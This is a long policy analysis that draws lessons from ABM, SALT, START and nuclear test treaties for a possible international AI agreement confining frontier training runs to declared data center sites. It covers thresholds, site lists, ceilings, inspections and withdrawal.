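In an internal note, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) agreed that the radar violated Article VI because its antenna faced into the country, to cover a possible missile attack from the northeast. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans numerous explanations about space tracking, which the Americans disputed. He based his own conclusion on the antenna's direction, which the United States could see for itself.

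The Soviet Union later pledged to dismantle the radar. The rule on location had made the violation hard to deny, but the Soviet Union still acted slowly. Five years after the first complaint, the United States was still asking it to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations.

The United States had to defend its own radars against the same rule. It was replacing early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, neither of which was on American territory, with large phased-array ones. It argued that the treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future", and that both sites were older than the treaty. The Soviets objected that the new radars were much more than repairs and proposed linking their removal to Krasnoyarsk. As with the Kamchatka radar, an exemption for existing sites left room for argument about new equipment.

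Location would be a poorer guide to the use of a data center than to that of a radar, because a training run does not depend on which part of a country the data center is in or which way it faces. The way an operator connects its chips might be better evidence of their purpose.

### The speed limits of 1997

American tests in the 1980s showed that whether a test counted as an ABM test could depend heavily on the target. In June 1984, an interceptor that used parts from retired systems struck a mock warhead above the Pacific. The United States accepted that the interceptor was of a type tested in an ABM mode, which made it an ABM interceptor. The test was lawful because it used a fixed land-based launcher at an agreed range.

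On May 21, 1987, an experimental interceptor called FLAGE destroyed a Lance, a short-range battlefield missile, at 12,000 feet over White Sands. White Sands was also an ABM test range, but the United States said this was not an ABM test because the Lance did not fly like a strategic missile. In the American view, it therefore did not matter whether FLAGE's launcher was mobile.

The Lance was an easy case because of its short range. The treaty did not define a strategic ballistic missile, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the two countries had relied instead on their 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. That agreement covered a Soviet submarine-launched missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers.

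By the 1990s this standard had become awkward. The United States wanted better theater missile defenses, which protect troops and allies from missiles used within a region. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Persian Gulf war had increased interest in them. But some regional missiles, such as China's CSS-2 with its range of 3,500 kilometers, could now travel farther than the old Soviet submarine missile. A defense against the CSS-2 might count as an ABM system even if nobody had tested that defense against a modern strategic missile.

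The United States proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second, about the speed the CSS-2 reached. Russia suggested 3 kilometers per second for the target and wanted the same limit on the interceptor's speed. It also objected to waiting for a demonstration, since a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having been tested against them. Each side could cite Article VI, which prohibited both ABM capabilities and ABM tests.

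The U.S. Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, just below the proposed speed limit. The limit would have ruled out the interceptors the U.S. Navy was considering, which had speeds between 4 and 4.8 kilometers per second.

The two countries reached a compromise, which they signed with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on September 26, 1997. The texts in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* set these conditions for defenses against non-strategic missiles:

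| Interceptor's speed | Limits on the target in tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | Speed up to 5 km per second and range up to 3,500 km | The parties accept that the system is outside the treaty's ABM limits |
| Above 3 km per second | The same limits, and no space-based interceptors | Each country still has to judge whether the system complies |

A country could build an interceptor faster than three kilometers per second, but it did not get the automatic approval given to slower ones. It still had to compare its system with the secret criteria of 1978, which the new agreements left unchanged.

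To prevent arguments about the numbers, the parties agreed to measure speeds relative to the Earth and to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 kilometers per second. If a country tested a missile even once against a ballistic target, it had to count that missile as an interceptor in all its launches.

The agreements never entered into force. They were to take effect together with a memorandum naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. All five signatories had to ratify or approve that memorandum. By April 2000 the Clinton administration had still not sent the documents to the Senate, where many members opposed them or the treaty itself. The treaty ended two years later.

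### Exact limits and general language

Graybeal argued in 1979 against defining "tested in an ABM mode" with numerical limits. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that specific limits could "invite the other side to design around the limitations". General language gave a country more freedom to challenge conduct it found suspicious.

He also thought the vague wording helped intelligence agencies. The treaty banned deliberate concealment from national technical means but didn't say exactly what this covered. For example, it didn't say whether a country could encrypt telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during tests. If the United States had specified which data it needed, it would have told the Soviet Union something about how it monitored the tests.

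In the same testimony, however, Graybeal called clear and mutually agreed definitions essential. The parties had to agree on "what is limited and the nature and extent of the limitations". He cited the Soviet SS-19 missile, which the United States could object to only on the basis of its own definition of a heavy missile. He warned senators that Soviet silence about an American statement did not amount to agreement.

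A treaty can reconcile these positions by defining precisely what it limits and using broader language for the ways a country might evade the limits. Interceptors and launchers need definitions because the parties have to count them. The ways of testing an air-defense radar against missiles are harder to list in advance, and a country that wants to evade the limits can look for one the list omits.

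The SA-5 case gives this view some support. The general ban let the United States complain about one radar long before the Soviet Union could have upgraded the whole system, and the trouble with the American statement came from a specific exemption. The 1985 understanding also supports this view, because its exact wording left out two practices that concerned the United States.

But general language makes it hard for a country that wants to comply to know what the treaty allows. The United States entered the 1990s negotiations to find out which defenses it could develop without a dispute. The 1997 agreements settled this only for slower interceptors. Some members of Congress feared that officials would hold back the faster ones to avoid long arguments with Russia about compliance.

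The exact limits of 1997 also supported part of Graybeal's warning. The United States had proposed 5 kilometers per second so that it could test defenses against missiles like the CSS-2, and it recognized that such defenses might have some theoretical ability to stop strategic missiles. Russia accepted the figure but also obtained promises that neither country would deploy these systems against the other or in numbers out of proportion to the regional threat. The parties evidently did not think numerical limits were enough by themselves.

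In 1972 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told the Senate that tests of non-ABM defenses should involve targets no faster than 2 kilometers per second and interceptions no higher than 40 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States gave tests above these figures a further review under the 1978 standards, rather than treating them all as ABM tests. Exceeding the figures did not itself break the treaty, so officials could keep them low without banning every test above them.

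The parties to an AI agreement would face the same choice if they set a numerical limit on data center traffic. If exceeding the limit were a violation, they would have to set it high enough to allow ordinary inference, and a developer could try to redesign its training to stay below it. If exceeding it only triggered a closer inspection, they could set it lower and leave less room for such evasion, but inspectors would have to examine more compliant sites.

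## Test sites in the SALT, START and nuclear testing treaties

The ABM Treaty's exemption for test ranges was fairly safe because an interceptor at Kwajalein, in the middle of the Pacific, could not defend an American city. An ICBM at a test range is more of a problem because it may be identical to a missile at an operational base and could hit the other country from either place. The treaties on offensive missiles therefore had to keep test launchers from becoming a reserve force. The two countries took about twenty years to get from a vague promise on this to exact numbers.

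The *Interim Agreement* (1972), signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, barred both countries from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The United States had 1,054 in operation, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in operation or under construction. An agreed statement set separate rules for launchers used to test missiles and train crews, including those for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). It allowed "no significant increase" in their number and barred both countries from building or converting ICBM launchers at test ranges for any other purpose.

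The delegations did not say how large an increase had to be to count as significant. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), set the threshold at 15 percent. But the figures that the two governments published with the treaty did not include the number of test launchers, which was the baseline for that percentage.

SALT II never entered into force, but it dealt with test ranges more carefully than the ABM Treaty. It exempted test and training launchers from its ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, provided that a country used them only for those purposes and never converted them into launchers covered by the ceiling. It also named the ranges where each country tested ICBMs: near Santa Maria in California and at Cape Canaveral in Florida for the United States, and in the areas of Tyura-Tam and Plesetskaya for the Soviet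 Union. Both governments signed this list, unlike the American list of ABM ranges. If either country used another range to test ICBMs, it had to report the location to the SCC.

A launcher did not count as a test launcher just because it was at a named range. Tyura-Tam had eighteen launchers for fractional orbital missiles, which would carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit and which SALT II banned. The treaty required the Soviet Union to dismantle or destroy twelve of the launchers within eight months and allowed it to convert the other six for testing missiles.

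### The ceilings in START I

START I, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1991), limited each country to 1,600 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers. It also replaced the percentage for test launchers with fixed ceilings, which covered all of a country's test ranges together:

| | First seven years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test launchers | 45 | 40 |
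| Fixed test launchers | 25 | 20 |
| Mobile test launchers | 20 | 20 |
| ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35 | 25 |

Unlike the ABM Treaty, START I limited the number of missiles at test ranges as well as the number of launchers, and it allowed fewer missiles than launchers. So a country with 40 test launchers could not have loaded all of them at once. The treaty also banned rapid reloading.

Missiles in storage could have undermined these numbers, so START I restricted where a country could keep missiles it had not deployed. It allowed them at factories, repair and storage facilities, loading facilities, conversion or elimination facilities, submarine bases, maintenance facilities at ICBM bases, test ranges and space launch facilities, and in transit for up to 30 days. Prototypes could not go to submarine bases or to the maintenance facilities at ICBM bases, which kept them away from launchers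 that might have fired them in a war.

Test launchers could be located only at test ranges, and a range had to be at least 100 kilometers from any silo base, rail base or deployment area for mobile missiles. Launchers carried on trains could leave their range for up to 30 days, because a country could hardly test them without moving them by rail, but they had to return to the same range. Only one train, with no more than three launchers, could be away at a time, and a country could send out no more than six launchers a year.

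A country that brought a deployed mobile launcher to a test range could either count it as a test launcher or keep counting it as deployed, in which case it could stay for no more than 45 days. Either way, the launcher remained under one of the ceilings, so a country could not exempt it from the limits by moving it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for chips that an operator switched between training and inference.

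An ICBM can also launch a satellite. START I allowed each country to use ICBMs this way at up to five space launch facilities, with a total of up to 20 launchers. It banned flight tests at those facilities of missiles equipped with reentry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

### What a flight test revealed

All these rules were easier to check because nobody can test an ICBM at full range in secret. SALT II defined ICBM launchers by the range of their missiles, which had to exceed 5,500 kilometers, so a full-range test ends thousands of kilometers from where it starts.

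Unlike an AI training run, a missile test has a flight path and an impact area. Satellites can photograph preparations at the launcher and detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Radars outside the country may be able to follow the missile once it climbs far above the atmosphere. During the flight, the missile radios telemetry to engineers on the ground, and another country can record the signals if it has a receiver within range. The reentry vehicles come down in the impact area, where the testing country usually has radars and other instruments, as the Soviet Union did on Kamchatka.

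A country's flight tests also determined how many reentry vehicles the other country would count on its deployed missiles. START I generally counted each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles the country had flight-tested on that type. A maneuver for releasing a reentry vehicle counted even if the missile released nothing. If a missile released four reentry vehicles and performed the maneuvers for releasing three more, the test counted as one with seven, so a country couldn't practice releasing seven and then declare four.

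Telemetry helped with this and with estimating how much weight a missile could carry. SALT II let each country encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. The rule was hard to enforce because a country that received only encrypted data could not easily show that the hidden information mattered for verification.

START I required the testing country to broadcast all the measurements made on board the missile during every flight test. The country could choose what to measure, but it could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After the test, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help the other side analyze them.

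The treaty made an exception for up to eleven flight tests a year, in which a country could encrypt its measurements or store them in a capsule. A flight on which it did both counted as two. The country could use the exception on no more than four flights of any missile type that had flown with a mechanism for dispensing reentry vehicles.

The rules on notice also became stricter. SALT II required advance notice of planned ICBM launches, except for single launches from a test range or deployment area that would stay within the country's own territory. An ordinary Soviet test ending on Kamchatka was therefore exempt, while an American test from California into the Pacific needed notice. START I's general requirement to give notice of flight tests had no such exemption. The two governments sent these notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and each had to acknowledge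 a message within an hour.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped the separate ceilings on test launchers and on missiles at test ranges. It instead counted test launchers toward a general limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It kept launch notices and rules on where non-deployed missiles and launchers could be, but reduced the exchange of telemetry to an equal number of launches on each side, at most five a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. A separate 1988 agreement, which required at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and SLBM launches, did not depend on New START.

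### The net over a test silo

The *Interim Agreement* banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification but did not mention test ranges. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over an ICBM test silo that the Soviet Union was converting at one of its ranges.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to increase the dimensions of ICBM silos significantly, which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. According to the State Department's report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's volume, the United States argued that it could not check this through a net. The Soviet Union replied that the agreement did not apply to the activity in question, but then removed the net without conceding the point.

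From 1973 the United States also covered Minuteman silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, to keep out the weather during modernization work. Four to twelve shelters were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union complained that this could be deliberate concealment. In 1977 the United States reduced the shelters by almost half, but the Soviet side said they still hindered its satellites. The United States later said it was prepared to stop using them.

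SALT II addressed both complaints. It applied the ban on deliberate concealment to testing, including attempts to hide which launcher a missile had come from, and it prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

START I kept the ban on cover and concealment at test ranges but allowed both at ICBM bases and deployment areas, where a country might want to protect its missiles from attack. A state might accept a similar bargain for AI: in return for permission to train at declared sites, it would open them to more scrutiny than its inference sites. But the verifier would still have to find out whether anyone was training at the inference sites.

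### Explosions for peaceful purposes

Nuclear explosives are more like AI chips than ICBMs are, because the same device can serve a permitted or a restricted purpose. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a program of nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The United States had also tried this but had not found a use that was both feasible and economical. A White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), acknowledged that there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear weapon and that of a peaceful nuclear explosive.

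The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Under its original protocol, each country could test weapons only in areas whose boundaries it had given to the other.

Keeping the tests in known places made them easier to measure. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from vibrations in the ground, but an explosion of a given size produces different vibrations in different rock. The countries therefore agreed to exchange information on the geology of each testing area and, where available, the yields of two past explosions there. Each country could use those two explosions to calibrate its instruments for the other tests in that area.

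The protocol classified explosions by location, so nobody had to examine the device. Every underground nuclear explosion at a declared site counted as a weapon test, even if its purpose was peaceful. Explosions anywhere else fell outside the weapon-test treaty, which would have let a country set off a larger weapon elsewhere by claiming that the explosion was for engineering.

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) closed this loophole by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It also required any explosion outside the weapon test sites to have a peaceful application. In an agreed statement, the two governments added that testing a new nuclear explosive was not a peaceful application, even if the explosive was for civil engineering, and that they would do all such development at the weapon test sites.

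A country could set off several explosives almost together, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other could measure each one. The duties grew with the total planned yield:

| Total planned yield | First notice before placing the explosives | Observers from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | 90 days | None |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | 180 days | Only if both countries thought it appropriate |
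| 150 to 500 kilotons | 180 days | Yes, with equipment to measure each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | 180 days | Yes, and they could also set up local seismic stations |

The notice had to give the purpose, place, date and yield of the explosion and the type of rock. According to the White House paper, large groups of explosions required observers because distant seismic instruments would register only their total yield. An observer's cable went into the hole with each explosive and measured the speed of the shock wave. For explosives of 20 kilotons or more, the distance in meters between the canister and the nearest end of the cable was three times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or 15 meters for a yield of 125 kilotons.

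Both countries wanted to keep their weapon designs secret. Observers could not look inside the canister or at design documents, and the host country's personnel took any photographs, using instant cameras that the visitors supplied. Because measuring equipment could have contained spying devices, the visitors had to bring two identical sets. The host chose one to measure the explosion and could keep the other for up to 30 days afterward. Inspectors at a data center would face much the same suspicion, because the host would want to keep its model weights secret.

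These arrangements were better at confirming an explosion's size than its purpose. Below 100 kilotons, the other country had to rely on the notices and its own distant sensors. A weapon designer might have learned something from a peaceful explosion, although the agreed statement banned the use there of equipment or procedures related only to weapon tests. Applying the same yield limit to peaceful explosions and weapon tests was probably the more important safeguard, because a country gained no extra yield by moving a weapon test elsewhere and calling it peaceful.

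The treatment of peaceful nuclear explosions is a less encouraging precedent for unrestricted inference than the missile ranges are. Because peaceful nuclear devices and weapons were alike, the two governments applied the same limit to each explosion wherever it took place. In 1976 they agreed to give observers more access outside the weapon test sites than inside them. Neither country could end the treaty on peaceful explosions while the weapon-test treaty remained in force.

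Both treaties entered into force on December 11, 1990, according to the U.S. Department of State's annotated text of the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* (1976). By then the governments had written new protocols. The protocol for weapon tests named Nevada as the test site for the United States, and Novaya Zemlya and Semipalatinsk as the sites for the Soviet Union. It also gave each country the right to make on-site inspections of the other's weapon tests above 35 kilotons, or on-site measurements of those above 50 kilotons. A country that wanted to open a new site or enlarge an old one had to send a description and a boundary map at least twelve months before the first test in the new area.

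## What a treaty with declared AI training sites would say

None of the closest written proposals confines frontier AI training to listed sites while leaving inference unrestricted everywhere else. But each contains part of the idea, and together they provide material for most of the clauses a test-range treaty for AI would need.

### Four proposals and how they treat sites

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

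- Developers could carry out runs of up to 10²² FLOP without asking anyone.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody could carry out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further.

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The draft therefore has no equivalent of Kwajalein. It bans frontier training at every site, declared or not, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

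The draft confines chips, rather than training, to declared facilities. Any group of connected AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, even if its owner used it only for inference. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models, but only clusters of that size or smaller could be unmonitored.

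Under *Article IV*, an earlier version of the training rules, a medium-sized training run counted as approved if the treaty's inspectorate neither objected nor asked for more time within 30 days. In the later draft, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can block such a run.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a plan that relies more on fear of sabotage than on agreed limits. It predicts that if a state came close to building a dominant AI, rivals would attack the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with missiles. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It recommends putting large data centers in remote places and using inspections to help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers. This would give ordinary inference some protection, but the deterrence plan includes no list of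 training sites and no rule against training elsewhere.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would apply the rules to chips through a second processor in the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the AI chip. This processor would report on what the chip did or block forbidden uses. States could fit these devices only to chips of particular concern, such as those in data centers for training and testing, or to every new data center AI chip. Inspectors would keep a registry of data centers and make random visits to look for tampering and unregistered clusters. The registry would record where the chips were, but would not designate the only places where training was allowed.

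*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to the range model on where training would happen. It explores a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that could bring frontier training runs together at highly secure facilities. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor each country's own AI rules. But the alliance would choose its own sites, whereas the ABM Treaty had two rivals accept limits on each other. Countries outside the agency's safeguards could also lose access to the chips needed for large-scale inference, so inference would not be entirely unrestricted.

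| Proposal | Frontier training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Banned everywhere, with possible exceptions | Monitored on anything larger than 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not tied to listed sites, but open to sabotage | Inspections help spare consumer services from attack |
| Aarne and Petrie | Allowed on chips that follow agreed rules | May come under the same kind of rules |
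| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Could move to one alliance's secure facilities | Depends on access to controlled chips |

### Six clauses on the missile pattern

A treaty closer to the missile ranges could have six main clauses:

| Clause | What it could require | Missile provision it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Covered runs | Training above a set number of FLOP only at declared sites | The 1978 rule that the largest phased-array measuring radars could stand only at ABM test ranges |
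| Site list | Every training site named in the text, with a boundary map | SALT II's signed list of ICBM test ranges |
| New sites | Notice before the first covered run | The 1978 procedure for adding an ABM test range |
| Ceiling | A limit on total training capacity across all declared sites | The ABM Treaty's 15 test launchers per country |
| Inference sites | Any number of chips, but no covered runs | The ban on testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode" |
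| Consultative body | A private commission for questions about compliance | The Standing Consultative Commission |

### Which runs to cover

Like the 1978 radar rule, the first clause would apply only above a measurable threshold, which for AI would be the FLOP used in a training run. The threshold could be higher than the one in MIRI's draft, since runs above it would still be legal at declared sites. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have covered about 30 models by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft from May 2026.

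A run of that size can finish quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, working at half their top speed in a low-precision format, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is operating 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same speed per H100-equivalent, Horinger would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours. A real run would probably be less efficient, but it could still begin and end between updates of the register in MIRI's draft, which are up to 90 days apart. A state would therefore have to declare a covered run before starting it, much as START I required notice before a flight test.

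The threshold would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, and that run would be legal at an undeclared site.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried by this because the same improvements help developers with the most chips, who would stay ahead and could use their better models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, the treaty only has to cover the frontier as it advances, and its threshold could even rise. This is a reasonable answer if the danger comes from one state's lead over another, but it is much less reassuring if the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because a model keeps that ability when a better one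 appears.

### The list and how to add to it

No public count of frontier training sites appears to exist, but large AI data centers are easier to count. Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and judged that only two of the sites they examined, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, were likely to be as large as Horinger or slightly larger. A Chinese list limited to sites of this size could therefore be very short.

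A data center's size does not show whether anyone trains models there. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger's servers are mainly for training and running large models, and the campus probably has many kinds of users. At Ulanqab, Envision Group opened a campus in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The company emphasizes how many tokens, or pieces of text, the campus can produce, which suggests it is meant for running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes another large site whose purpose a verifier would have to establish.

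Horinger also shows why the list would need maps. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left the northern zone out of their estimate because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. If the treaty drew the boundary around the whole campus, Huawei could fill the northern buildings with AI chips without changing the list. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings. A boundary around only the four buildings that now have dense cooling would require notice of each expansion.

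It is also unclear how often a single frontier run uses several campuses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) refers to one American data center's contribution to a current frontier run, which implies that others may contribute too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered it significantly uncertain whether training across data centers was feasible. The treaty would have to apply its threshold to the total computation that goes into one model and require every participating site to be on the list. Otherwise a developer could divide a covered run among four inference sites and keep each part below the threshold.

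Requiring notice within 30 days of starting construction, as for new ABM ranges, might give useful warning of a new AI site. Finke reports that the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest build planned for a site of a gigawatt or more is due to take twelve. But a state could turn an existing inference site into a training site without building anything, so the deadline would never apply. Tying the notice to the first covered run would be safer.

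Requiring twelve months' notice of a new training site, as for new nuclear test areas, would leave a quickly built site idle for much of a year. For moving AI chips, Scher and colleagues would require states to give only 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

### What equal ceilings would mean

If the treaty capped total training capacity, as the ABM Treaty capped test launchers, the number of sites wouldn't matter much. The cap would have to be measured in H100-equivalents, because chips differ so much in performance. By Cottier and Bye's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, while 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips amount to 76,000.

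Equal limits on test launchers were easy to accept because neither country had to give up much. Equal limits on AI training would be harder to accept. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times that of Horinger.

If each country could use 100,000 H100-equivalents for covered runs, China could declare Horinger and still have some of its allowance left. The United States could use less than a tenth of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, and no chips anywhere else for such runs. The remaining million or so H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could legally do inference, but they would be a large reserve if the United States ever left the treaty.

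A ceiling of 1.1 million H100-equivalents would let the United States keep all of Colossus 2 for training, but it would hardly restrict China. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. China could move them all to a declared site and still be well below the limit. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

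The 1972 Interim Agreement set a precedent for unequal ceilings by freezing US and Soviet ICBM launchers at different numbers. But a freeze on AI training capacity would preserve the American lead, and China would have little reason to accept one unless it got something in return. Finke puts the lead at around seven months, measured by the models each country produces.

Trade policy could also change the balance soon after the parties had agreed on numbers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a vital component of AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied, these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power will still be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026. But the Council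 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

A ceiling would also be hard to check from space. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images and from Huawei's chip sales. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so their method could not show whether the site exceeded a limit of 100,000. Someone would have to go inside a data center to count its chips, whereas a satellite could count 15 fixed launchers.

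### What inference sites could do

A treaty modeled on missile test ranges would let a company put any number of chips at an inference site as long as nobody used them for a covered training run. This would be the treaty's largest departure from MIRI's draft, which would keep all but the smallest clusters under monitoring.

A promise not to train would be weak by itself, so the treaty might also restrict hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could be limited to inference, or to training on models approved by an international authority. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could limit interconnect bandwidth to hinder prohibited training. With either measure, companies could do as much inference as they liked but would have to accept rules about their hardware.

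Leaving inference unrestricted also faces a more basic objection. Scher and colleagues argue that controls on training are enough only if they start before anyone trains a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, or that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, the rules have to cover inference too. A treaty that only moved frontier training to declared sites would still let developers create such a model there.

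The treaty could partly remedy this by keeping a newly trained model at the declared site until it had passed agreed safety tests, much as START I kept prototype missiles away from submarine bases. This would make confinement much more valuable, but the treaty would then limit inference as well as training, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as passing.

### Who would consult and inspect

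An AI commission would need deadlines to avoid delays like the one over the Kamchatka radar. MIRI's draft gives a state five days to answer a question about compliance. Disputes then go to an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and at first have only the United States and China as members. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, so each would also gather its own intelligence.

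Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked at who did the inspecting in earlier treaties. Using a database at Uppsala University, they studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found three models:

- The parties inspected each other. For thirteen years, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.
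- The treaty created a new organization with its own inspectors, such as the one in The Hague that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.
- The parties gave the work to an organization that already existed.

Parties to two-country treaties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent for two-country treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. These figures show what states chose, not necessarily what worked best. They suggest that a treaty between the United States and China could begin with mutual inspection but would probably need an independent inspectorate if many other countries joined.

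In the database, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many members should protect such monitoring too, although this would be new.

They also describe three limits of the comparison. The first is that AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a banned substance is present. The range model avoids some of this problem because inspectors at an inference site would only need to know whether a covered run was taking place, though they would still have to tell training from inference on the same chips.

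An AI inspectorate could have trouble matching industry pay. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a treaty would have to let its inspectorate revise technical procedures without every government ratifying them again.

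Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anything unusual. Some visits would start automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand inspections of a country with a powerful protector. The proposal came from a two-day research event in April 2026 and does not specify what should trigger an automatic visit.

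The treaty would also need to let states withdraw. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and MIRI's draft requires twelve. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that caps training, because a state might need to respond quickly if a country outside the treaty began building a rival data center. But a shorter notice period would also give the other parties less time to react to a withdrawal. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including the ABM Treaty and START, set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

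### Whether declared sites would be targets

A list of training sites could also help rivals choose targets to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this vulnerability as useful, because states would hesitate to seek a dominant AI if rivals could disable the project. The paper cites the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, as a precedent for states agreeing not to fortify large data centers. Putting a data center deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

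The paper recommends putting data centers in remote locations so that fewer people would die in an attack, which is also why governments kept missile silos away from cities. Yet it criticizes a government-run AI project in the American desert because satellites could easily observe it and an enemy could strike it first. The two positions are compatible if the desert project is a bid for dominance and the remote data centers are open to inspection, but an observer might not know which kind of site it was seeing.

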